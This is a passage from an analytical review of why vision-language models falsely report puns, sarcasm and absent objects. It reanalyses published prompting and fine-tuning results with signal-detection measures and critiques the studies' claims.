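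Some explanations of related errors are equally untested. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) asked six small vision-language models to score how well portraits of fantasy characters matched their descriptions. In 6.0% to 22.3% of cases, a model gave a score of at least 70 out of 100 while its explanation mentioned few of the described features. Qwen2-VL almost never combined a low score with an explanation that named the missing features.

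Shah and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes high scores a safe default for small models, and that the models' training examples contain too much praise. They tested neither idea. The smaller models gave more unsupported high scores, but the six models came from different developers, so differences in training could explain some of that pattern. A short explanation can also leave out features the model used, which would make a justified score look unsupported.

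Controlled evidence on the effect of training comes mainly from other tasks. In *VaPR*, for example, preference training weakened the lean towards "yes". For three of the six models in *Represented but misread*, the developers had published versions from each stage of post-training, which showed when the answers changed. In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, two of the three, sensitivity on textbook summaries fell during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate example answers, and changed little in the later stages based on preferences or rewards. Rewards for pleasing people were therefore not the main cause, at least in these two models.

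The same study also trained a base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. The added examples improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But they made it more likely to favour the wrong answer about chat messages, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats.

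A small number of examples can therefore change how a model uses information it already has, but the change may not carry over to other material, even if the labels are correct. To test the proposed cause of false puns, researchers could train copies of one vision-language model on the same captioned pictures, varying only the share labelled "not a pun". If that share mainly affects the threshold for reporting a pun, the copies should differ in how readily they report puns but distinguish puns from non-puns about equally well.

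## Do better prompts or longer reasoning reduce it?

Some prompts reduce over-interpretation substantially, but their effect varies between models, and some requests for more reasoning make the problem worse. A prompt can reduce false reports of puns by helping a model tell puns from non-puns, or by making it label fewer things as puns, which also makes it miss more real ones. Sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c) help separate these effects. Both are calculated in this section from the published rates.

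### Asking for an explanation

In MultiPun's explanation task, a model that reports a pun must also explain the joke and name its four parts: the printed word, the hidden word, the object and the behaviour. GPT-5.1 rejected 91.0% of the non-puns made from homophonic puns in this task, compared with 37.9% in the detection task, but its true-positive rate fell from 93.3% to 79.4%. It reported about 206 fewer false puns among the 388 non-puns and missed about 27 more of the 194 real puns. It became better at telling puns from non-puns (d′ rose from 1.19 to 2.16) and more cautious about reporting a pun (c rose from −0.90 to +0.26).

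Other models responded differently. Gemini 3 Pro's true-negative rate rose from 26.8% to 68.6%, while its detection rate for real puns fell by only one percentage point. Llama 4 Scout's true-negative rate rose from 42.3% to 62.4%, but its d′ stayed at about 1.2, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling real puns from false ones. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything.

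Xu and colleagues suggest that asking a model to explain a pun grounds its judgement in evidence. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the explanation prompt also adds a definition of a pun and a "critical rule" listing several conditions that must all hold, including a real link between the picture and the caption.

The model also gives its verdict before its explanation, so if it answers directly, it cannot base the verdict on the explanation. The requirement to explain could still affect the verdict, and a model that reasons before answering could work out its explanation first.

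The localisation task allows a partial comparison because its prompt includes a definition but not the strict rule. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better there than in detection, but both rejected far more non-puns in the explanation task, so the strict rule is a plausible cause of their gain. GPT-5.1 made most of its gain in localisation, without the strict rule. Adding the rule to the detection prompt, without asking for an explanation, would help separate the effect of the rule from that of explaining.

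### Pun-CoT step by step

Pun-CoT is a longer version of the explanation prompt that Xu and colleagues wrote to prevent the four kinds of false pun they had found. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that a model goes through before it answers. The prompt sets out three stages:

1. Describe exactly which object is in the picture, without guessing from the caption.
2. Find the exact words of the caption, without replacing any of them with the usual word of an idiom, and list the possible pun words.
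3. For each candidate, check that the two words really sound similar or that the one word has two established meanings. Then check that the picture connects to the caption through that word, and reject weak or invented links.

The table compares the ordinary explanation prompt with Pun-CoT on homophonic items. TPR and TNR are in percent.

| Model | TPR | TNR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4 → 84.0 | 91.0 → 91.5 | 2.2 → 2.4 | +0.3 → +0.2 |
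| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 87.6 | 78.6 → 83.5 | 1.8 → 2.1 | −0.1 → −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 2.4 → 2.3 | −0.7 → −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9 → 94.8 | 35.3 → 49.5 | 1.5 → 1.6 | −1.1 → −0.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.9 → 86.6 | 62.4 → 62.9 | 1.2 → 1.4 | −0.3 → −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 41.8 → 79.9 | 88.1 → 49.5 | 1.0 → 0.8 | +0.7 → −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 94.3 → 97.4 | 20.9 → 21.4 | 0.8 → 1.2 | −1.2 → −1.4 |
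| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 3.1 → 97.9 | 97.2 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 | +1.9 → −1.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 83.5 → 94.8 | 62.9 → 60.8 | 1.3 → 1.9 | −0.3 → −0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 94.3 → 97.9 | 38.7 → 77.6 | 1.3 → 2.8 | −0.9 → −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 98.5 → 88.7 | 39.9 → 56.7 | 1.9 → 1.4 | −1.2 → −0.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved most. It rejected twice as many non-puns and also accepted more of the real puns, so greater caution alone cannot explain the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for non-puns rose by 14 points, but its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes puns from non-puns, rose only slightly. Most of the change came from a stricter threshold for calling something a pun. Its d′ rose more on homographic items, from about 1.4 to 1.9.

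The F1 score rose for every model, including some that became worse at telling puns from non-puns. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's F1 rose from 0.505 to 0.569 because it found many more real puns, but it also labeled about half of the non-puns as puns, up from 12%. Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking's F1 rose even though its d′, a measure of how well it separates puns from non-puns, fell by about 0.5. LLaVA's F1 rose from 0.057 to 0.501, which is what a program that always answered "pun" would score. This was about 45% of the 11 models' total F1 gain on homophonic items.

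Xu and colleagues attribute the F1 gains mainly to models rejecting non-puns more often. That is true of Claude and the two Qwen thinking models, but three models rejected fewer non-puns with Pun-CoT, and three others improved by only half a point.

### What else is in the Pun-CoT prompt

The prompt also tells the model, "when in doubt, classify as NOT a pun". This asks the model to raise its threshold for answering "pun", which could reduce false puns even if the model ignored all three stages. The threshold rose clearly for Claude and the two Qwen thinking models, but it fell for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, LLaVA and GLM-4.1V.

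Several of the prompt's examples also match negative items in the paper. The prompt includes warnings that "banana" does not sound like "soul" and has no meaning related to "pair", and an instruction not to read "lamp" as "fan". Xu and colleagues show these same errors for the banana and lamp cartoons. A few leaked answers among 388 non-puns cannot directly explain a 39-point rise, but the examples also reveal how the test's makers built the non-puns. A model could learn from them to treat an idiom with an odd noun as a likely non-pun, which would help less on material made differently.

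The name "chain of thought" is only partly accurate, because the prompt asks for all three stages but allows only the final answer, in a fixed format, as output. A model without a separate thinking phase therefore cannot write out its description of the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.1V, which have a thinking phase, made the two largest gains in d′. This suggests that the stages may work best when a model can write them out, although Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking also has a thinking phase and got worse.

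### Looking for the author's message

On PragMatch, the sarcasm test, written reasoning mostly increased false reports. Mukhametsharip and colleagues compared their one-sentence question with a five-step prompt. The five-step prompt had the model describe the image and what it means, do the same for the caption, explain what they mean together, state the author's intended message, and then say whether the caption was sarcastic. The table shows the change from the one-sentence question to the five-step prompt. Figures are percentages, and "both" is the share of images for which the model judged both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly.

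| Model | Sarcastic | Mismatched | Both | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 → 65.4 | 98.0 → 39.9 | 7.4 → 25.8 | 66.9 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 → 70.8 | 99.3 → 61.5 | 13.4 → 38.3 | 90.0 → 73.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5 → 96.7 | 85.9 → 29.9 | 50.6 → 28.1 | 85.5 → 74.8 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 → 56.9 | 96.7 → 58.7 | 10.2 → 28.8 | 82.5 → 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6 → 90.3 | 86.3 → 14.3 | 73.9 → 11.9 | 93.5 → 73.0 |
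| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9 → 35.8 | 70.1 → 74.6 | 52.2 → 19.4 | 81.6 → 65.3 |

With the five steps, InternVL2.5-8B called 60% of the mismatched captions sarcastic. AUROC fell for all four models in the main experiment and for the two added later, one larger and one smaller. Sensitivity also fell in the plain yes/no answers. The d′ of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model on the direct question, fell from about 2.2 to 0.2, which means it could barely tell a sarcastic caption from a mismatched one.

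Three models still got more pairs right with the five steps. When asked directly, they had reported sarcasm so rarely that almost any push towards "yes" would have helped. Similarly, when Dong and colleagues moved the threshold in text-only models without significantly changing sensitivity, accuracy rose for models whose threshold had been too high and fell for those whose threshold had been too low.

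The fourth step may explain many of the false reports, because it assumes that the author had a message to convey. In one example, the caption described a different photograph, of a man in a suit with his mouth open. InternVL2.5-8B wrote that the intended message was to highlight the contrast between this description and the real expression of the man in the picture. The model still answered "no" at first, but it changed to "yes" after the researchers added formatting typical of social media, and then cited the same mismatch as evidence.

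Nobody has tested the five steps without the fourth. Phi-3.5-vision also doesn't fit this explanation, since it reported less sarcasm with the longer prompt, but its result is less reliable. The researchers excluded answers without a clear "yes" or "no", and this model's wide confidence intervals suggest that few complete sets of answers were left.

The rise in false sarcasm recurred when Mukhametsharip and colleagues rebuilt the test from other posts. On the set from another part of MMSD2.0, LLaVA-v1.6-7B's accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 59.5% to 7.2%. On the main set, the steps helped all four original models separate sarcastic captions from literal ones, as measured by AUROC, but this benefit disappeared on the other MMSD2.0 set. Describing the image and the caption separately may make it easier to notice a conflict, but not to judge whether anyone intended it.

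### Models that think before they answer

Developers train some models to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer, whatever the prompt. Qwen3-VL comes in ordinary ("Instruct") and thinking versions. Xu and colleagues conclude that thinking harmed the 8B model and helped the 30B one, based on the 8B model's detection results and the 30B model's explanation results. A comparison within each task, shown here for homophonic items, gives the same pattern.

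| Task | 8B: TNR, ordinary → thinking | 8B: d′ | 30B: TNR, ordinary → thinking | 30B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19.3% → 5.4% | 0.6 → 0.7 | 1.8% → 10.6% | 0.2 → 1.1 |
| Localisation | 48.7% → 10.6% | 0.8 → 0.9 | 6.7% → 16.5% | 0.7 → 1.8 |
| Explanation | 88.1% → 38.7% | 1.0 → 1.3 | 20.9% → 39.9% | 0.8 → 1.9 |

The 30B thinking model accepted every real pun in localisation, so its d′ there uses the log-linear correction that Rayeed and colleagues also apply.

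The 8B thinking model rejected fewer non-puns than the ordinary version in every task, but it was slightly better at telling puns from non-puns, as measured by d′. It rejected fewer because it was much more likely to answer "pun" whether or not there was one. In the explanation task, it accepted 94.3% of the real puns, compared with 41.8% for the ordinary version. The 30B thinking model rejected more non-puns than its ordinary version and accepted at least as many real puns.

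Size may not be the reason for the difference. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 8B model does, and the ordinary and thinking versions were also trained differently.

Both thinking models were better at naming the hidden word of a real pun. In the explanation task, the 30B version named it in 81.2% of the homophonic puns it accepted, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary version. Xu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning lets a model explore more connections of sound and meaning. This could also lead a model to report a connection for a caption that has none, which would fit the 8B model's false positives.

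### When longer reasoning follows the question

The effect of reasoning also depends on how the question is worded. Wang and colleagues ran five models with and without reasoning on PVFH-Bench, the test with questions about absent look-alike objects. When the question was worded as if the absent object were there, reasoning lowered the average share of correct rejections from 60.9% to 40.2%. But when the models were asked directly whether the object was there, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 74.0% to 83.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 80.6% to 84.1%.

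More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the loaded questions concerned objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. In one case, the question was whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that there was no licence plate but that it had to answer anyway, then substituted another sign for the plate and replied "to the right". Increasing the reasoning effort did not steadily improve results for the two Seed models in which it was adjustable.

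A wrong written step can also mislead the model. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted a false statement about an image into a model's thinking, models tended to adopt it, even on questions they had answered correctly without it. They recovered much more often when the same evidence came as text instead of an image. Pun-CoT's first stage, describing the picture, is therefore useful only if the description is right, since the model may not check it against the picture later.

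*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models paid less attention to the image as their reasoning grew longer. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the length of the reasoning chain predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.776. A difficult question may produce both a long chain and a wrong answer, so this result does not prove that length causes errors.

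Reasoning can reduce one kind of error and increase another in the same model. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test of other kinds of hallucination, found that extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its rate of false claims about causes from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested explanation is that careful reading can settle a perceptual question, while a causal question leaves room to invent plausible steps. A question about a pun may resemble either kind, depending on whether the prompt has a definite answer, as in "does 'banana' sound like 'soul'?", or is open-ended, as in "what might this caption mean?"

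### Telling a model that the picture may not matter

Another approach is to warn the model that the image and text may not be linked. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, tested such a warning on a simpler task. They asked models to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, or how easily it brings an image to mind, from 1 to 7, and compared the answers with human ratings. Some prompts included a photograph found by searching for the word. The rating concerns the word in general, so the photograph should make little difference.

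Showing a photograph made a large difference for words that are hard to picture. Qwen2.5-VL rated "nature" 3 for concreteness when it saw a blank image, close to the human average of 2.92, but 5 when it saw a photograph. Across 500 words, replacing the blank image with a photograph raised the average imagery rating by 1.02 points for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.39 for people.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the image might be irrelevant and that the rating should depend only on the word. With photographs from ImageNet, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL's average error by 0.37 points on words that are hard to picture and hardly changed it on words that are easy to picture. When the model rated concreteness, the added sentence reduced the error on abstract words by 0.10 but increased it on concrete words by 0.24.

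The concreteness result is consistent with the warning lowering the model's ratings in general. Before the warning, Qwen2.5-VL rated abstract words about 0.95 points too high and concrete words 0.61 too low, so lower ratings would be more accurate for abstract words but less accurate for concrete ones. The photographs had also made the ratings of concrete words more accurate, and a model that ignores the photographs loses that benefit.

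Small wording changes mattered too. Telling the model to prioritize the word when it seemed mismatched with the image reduced the error on hard-to-picture words by 0.39. Telling it not to let irrelevant image content influence the rating increased that error by 0.17. Jiang and colleagues found benefits in several other models, mainly on hard-to-picture words.

This warning would not suit a visual pun, because the picture is part of the evidence. A closer equivalent would be to tell the model that the picture and caption may not share a second meaning, and ask it to check whether they do.

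### Which instructions help, and at what cost

The most promising instructions give the model a condition it can check, such as whether two words sound alike or whether a word has an established second meaning. The strict rule in MultiPun's explanation task and the third stage of Pun-CoT both do this, though neither has been tested on its own. The physical-fact question for illusions (which line is actually longer?) is similar. Questions that assume a message or an object are risky because a model can use its reasoning to supply whatever the question assumes.

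Telling a model to be cautious helps only if it says "yes" too readily. A worked example may help more. Wang and colleagues studied hateful memes and found that adding a single example to an Arabic prompt cut GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate on Arabic memes from 57% to 10%. That drop alone does not show whether the model judged the memes better or just became more reluctant to call anything hateful.

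Pun-CoT caused a moderate rise in missed puns for the strongest models. Compared with plain detection, it cut GPT-5.1's false puns from about 241 to 33 but raised its missed puns from 13 to 31. Gemini 3 Pro's false puns fell from about 284 to 109, and its missed puns rose from 4 to 8. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. A caption tool that misses a joke does little harm, but a content filter that misses hateful content to avoid false alarms may do a lot.

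Even at the better rates, many reports could be false where real puns are rare. If one in a hundred captioned pictures were a pun, about 9% of GPT-5.1's pun claims would be correct at its Pun-CoT rates, up from 1.5% at its detection rates.

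## Does training on negative examples reduce it?

Training on puns and matched non-puns greatly reduced how often the two models that had reported many false puns did so, but it also made them miss more than a quarter of the real puns. There is little evidence so far that such training helps with other kinds of material.

### Pun-Tuning

Xu and colleagues' method, Pun-Tuning, fine-tunes a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples. They split MultiPun in half. The training half has 666 items, made up of 222 puns and two non-puns for each. One non-pun states the hidden meaning, and the other features an unrelated object. The models trained on this set three times, with both the "pun" and the "non-pun" wording of the prompt. The puns came with good explanations for the models to imitate. They then tested the models on the other 669 items.

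The table shows results for homophonic items in the explanation task, before and after tuning. TPR and TNR are in percent, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Model | TPR | TNR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 94.3 → 73.2 | 20.9 → 94.8 | 0.8 → 2.2 | −1.2 → +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.9 → 72.2 | 62.4 → 91.8 | 1.2 → 2.0 | −0.3 → +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 41.8 → 57.7 | 88.1 → 93.8 | 1.0 → 1.7 | +0.7 → +0.7 |
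| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 3.1 → 49.5 | 97.2 → 97.4 | 0.0 → 1.9 | +1.9 → +1.0 |

Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct changed most. After tuning, it accepted about 10 of the 194 held-out non-puns and missed 26 of the 97 puns. At its old rates, it would have accepted about 153 non-puns and missed five or six puns. Its d′ rose to about the level GPT-5.1 reached on the same task without tuning, so greater caution alone cannot explain the change. Pun-CoT, by contrast, had left the model rejecting 21.4% of non-puns.

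Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and LLaVA already rejected most non-puns in this task, so they improved mainly by finding more real puns. Results for homographic puns were similar.

After tuning, all four models leaned towards "not a pun". They may have learned this from the training set, in which two-thirds of the items were non-puns. For a model with a d′ of 2.2, the threshold that gives the fewest errors on such a mixture is c = +0.3, not far from Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct's +0.5. The test items had the same mixture, which favoured models with this lean. Training on equal numbers might have led the models to miss fewer real puns, but Xu and colleagues did not vary the proportion.

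They also did not train a version without non-puns, so their results do not separate the effect of the negative examples from the effects of practicing the task and having good explanations to copy.

The scores before tuning come from the whole benchmark and those after tuning from the held-out half. This mismatch cannot account for the main result, because Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct rejected only about 81 of all 388 homophonic non-puns before tuning. Even if all 81 were in the held-out half, its TNR there would have been 42%.

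### Are the tuned models less sensitive to wording?

Xu and colleagues conclude that tuning made the models more robust to prompt wording, but their figures are mixed. The table shows how many percentage points the TPR changed, before and after tuning, when the prompt asked about a "non-pun" instead of a "pun". For a robust model, the change would be close to zero.

| Model | Homophonic puns | Homographic puns |
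|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | −27.3 → −6.2 | −26.7 → −54.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −7.2 → −9.3 | −10.0 → −10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | −26.8 → −15.5 | −19.1 → −15.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | −1.5 → −10.3 | −1.2 → −23.8 |

The effect of prompt wording shrank in three of the eight comparisons and grew in five. Before tuning, Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct accepted 94.4% of the homographic puns with the first prompt and 67.7% with the second. After tuning, it accepted 72.2% and 17.4%, a wider gap. LLaVA's increases are less informative because it accepted almost no puns before tuning, so its rate could hardly fall.

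The published changes in TNR cannot be right as defined. For homophonic items, Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct has a TNR of 94.8% after tuning and a rise of 19.6 points with the second prompt, which would bring it to 114.4%. The same problem affects all four tuned models on both kinds of pun.

If the rise of 19.6 points is correct, the TNR with the first prompt was at most 80.4%. The model's d′ would then be at most about 1.5 instead of 2.2, still well above its value before tuning. Tuning therefore still reduced false puns despite this inconsistency, but the claim of robustness is poorly supported. The training also included both wordings, so even consistent figures would not show how the models respond to a new wording.

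### Learning to recognise the edit

Xu and colleagues made the training and test non-puns with the same two substitutions. A tuned model might therefore have learned to recognize the results of these substitutions, such as an idiom with an out-of-place noun. It would then do well on the held-out items without checking whether "banana" sounds like "soul".

Some versions of CLIP trained on harmful edits also marked down harmless ones. Kamath and colleagues also measured this as brittleness, counting a model as brittle on a picture if it scored the harmful edit above one of the two correct captions (the original and the harmless edit) but below the other. For edits that replaced a word or phrase, the original CLIP was brittle on 23.2% of pictures, while DAC-LLM and SVLC, two of the versions trained on harmful edits, were brittle on about 40%.

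Training on negative examples does not always cause this damage. When Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on their own harmful edits, brittleness fell slightly, to 21.0%, and the share of pictures for which the model scored both correct captions above the harmful edit rose from 46.8% to 55.7%. Adding harmless edits to the training data lowered brittleness to 16.9% and raised the share to 58.0%. Training on harmless edits alone raised the share only to 49.8%, because the model then had no examples of small changes that make a caption false.

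The harmless examples also had to be small edits. Adding ordinary paraphrases to SVLC's training only raised its accuracy on the three-caption test from 44.5% to 45.0%. The benefit of harmless edits also depended partly on whether the model was trained and tested on the same type of edit. A model trained only on swapped phrases scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 59.0% for a model trained on replacements.

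Edits that preserve the pun, such as "We make a wonderful pear", would test whether a tuned model rejects real puns just because they were edited. The spoiled puns in PunBreak and the naturally occurring non-puns in PUNMEMECN would test whether it still accepts non-puns as puns, since they were made or found differently from the non-puns used for tuning. Xu and colleagues report none of these tests and concede that their non-puns may not cover every way a model can fail.

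*Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning* (2023) had already combined the two kinds of edit. Its method rewrites sarcastic posts as non-sarcastic ones with similar words, and also makes changes that preserve the meaning. Contrastive training then encourages the classifier to separate posts by sarcasm rather than vocabulary.

### Rewarding correct answers about meaning

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Zhang, Niu and Li (2026), in *MetaphorStar*, used this method on true-or-false statements about metaphorical images. GPT-4.1 wrote the statements, including plausible false ones, and the researchers checked them. For each question, the model wrote five answers and received a reward r for each, based on whether the answer was correct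 and in the right format. The training signal for answer i was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

A positive value makes an answer more likely and a negative value makes it less likely.

Training on 984 statements raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a separate set of 50 images from 28% to 70%. These percentages probably count an image as correct only if the model judges all its statements correctly, because LLaVA-1.5 scored 0% before training, while random guessing would get about half of the individual statements right. With about ten statements per image and independent errors, this rise would correspond to an increase in accuracy per statement from about 88% to 96%.

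The published results combine true and false statements, so they do not show whether the model became less likely to accept a false meaning. All of the images are metaphorical, so a model can learn from them that a particular interpretation is wrong, but not that a picture has no hidden meaning.

Training the model to imitate another model's reasoning worked less well. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning that a Claude model had written for the same statements. Its true-or-false score rose only to 42%, and its score on multiple-choice questions about image meaning fell from 46% to 28%. Reinforcement learning alone raised the multiple-choice score to 74%. Pun-Tuning also appears to rely on imitation, so testing the tuned models in another format would help show how much they learned about puns.

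False-positive rates are available, at least indirectly, for sarcasm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SarcasmReasoner*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on video clips with sound and transcripts, from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. About half of the clips were not sarcastic. Training had three parts:

1. The model imitated correct reasoning by a larger model.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the right format.
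3. In the full method, a second model also checked whether the clip supported the evidence in each explanation. Supported evidence earned an extra reward, but only if the verdict was correct.

The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from the published F1 scores on the assumption that half of the test clips were sarcastic.

| Training | English: sarcasm found | English: false sarcasm | Chinese: sarcasm found | Chinese: false sarcasm |
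|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 60 | 76 | 67 |
| Imitation | 71 | 33 | 54 | 12 |
| Imitation and answer rewards | 71 | 30 | 67 | 15 |
| Full method | 82 | 37 | 76 | 22 |

The full method greatly reduced false reports of sarcasm and found at least as much real sarcasm as the untrained model. Its negative examples were ordinary clips, so the model could not have succeeded by recognising edits.

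However, the evidence reward raised the false-positive rate in both languages. On the Chinese clips, d′ was about 1.5 with or without the reward, so it mainly made the model more likely to report sarcasm, whether or not it was present. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and the full method was not significantly more accurate than the version without the reward.

The explanations did improve. Three people compared descriptions of the visual evidence in 50 English clips. They preferred the full method's descriptions in 55.3% of judgements and those from the version without the evidence reward in 14.0%. The rest were ties. However, an accurate description of a comedian smiling and waving both hands does not establish that the remark is sarcastic.

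### Does the training carry over to other errors?

No published study appears to have trained a model to reject false puns and then tested it on sarcasm, gestures or illusions. Some of the nearest evidence comes from MetaphorStar, which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge statements about metaphors. This did not make the model noticeably better at rejecting false claims in general. Its score went from 85.9 to 86.0 on POPE, the test of absent objects, and fell from 51.7 to 49.9 on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and altered images.

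Other researchers have trained CLIP on captions that state what is absent. Such captions are rare on the web. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used in pretraining contain a negation. For *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), researchers used a language model to suggest objects that were missing from a picture, then stated in the caption that they were absent. Zewe reports in *Study shows vision-language models can’t handle queries with negation words* that training on such captions improved image search by about 10% and multiple-choice accuracy by about 30%.

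Gains in search were smaller in a later test. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether the first image returned matched the whole query, including what should be absent. The original CLIP succeeded 40.3% of the time and the version trained on the 2025 captions 43.8%. NegCLIP, which other researchers had trained on a wider range of contrasts, reached 53.1%. On 900 shorter queries, the version trained on the 2025 captions did best at 53.1%, followed by NegCLIP at 46.0% and the original at 44.9%.

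ConCLIP, another version trained on negated captions, scored 30.7% on the short queries, worse than the original. It represents all negated captions in almost the same way, regardless of what is absent. It seems to have learned to recognise negated captions without distinguishing what they negate, much as a pun model might learn to recognise altered captions without checking for a pun.

Object detectors are a closer comparison, because they too can report objects that are not in the picture. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) studies detectors that search for whatever object the user names. One confidently detected a tractor in a picture of a golden retriever. Standard training sets rarely include pictures with none of the target objects. The developers of Grounding DINO 1.5 added many negative examples, but Ruis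 and colleagues still easily found confident errors in the strongest Grounding DINO models, such as a red panda detected as Jenga blocks.

Ruis and colleagues also tested the original Grounding DINO on two sets of labels for the same photographs. The detection threshold allowed only one false detection per 20 searches for an absent object. On the common categories from its training data, the detector kept 76% of its usual average precision, a measure of how completely and accurately it finds objects. On a much larger set of categories, it kept only 25%. They conclude that explicit negatives do not generalise to other categories. This evidence is indirect, because they did not train the same detector with and without negative examples.

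Their own remedy requires no training. These detectors divide their attention among the words in the prompt, so if "tractor" is the only word, it influences the whole picture. Added neutral tokens take some of that attention, and the program discards any object that the detector assigns to them. At the same strict threshold, this raised the average precision of one detector, LLMDet Swin-T, from 0.140 to 0.326. MultiPun's prompts already allow the answer "not a pun", so the lack of such an option is unlikely to explain the false puns.
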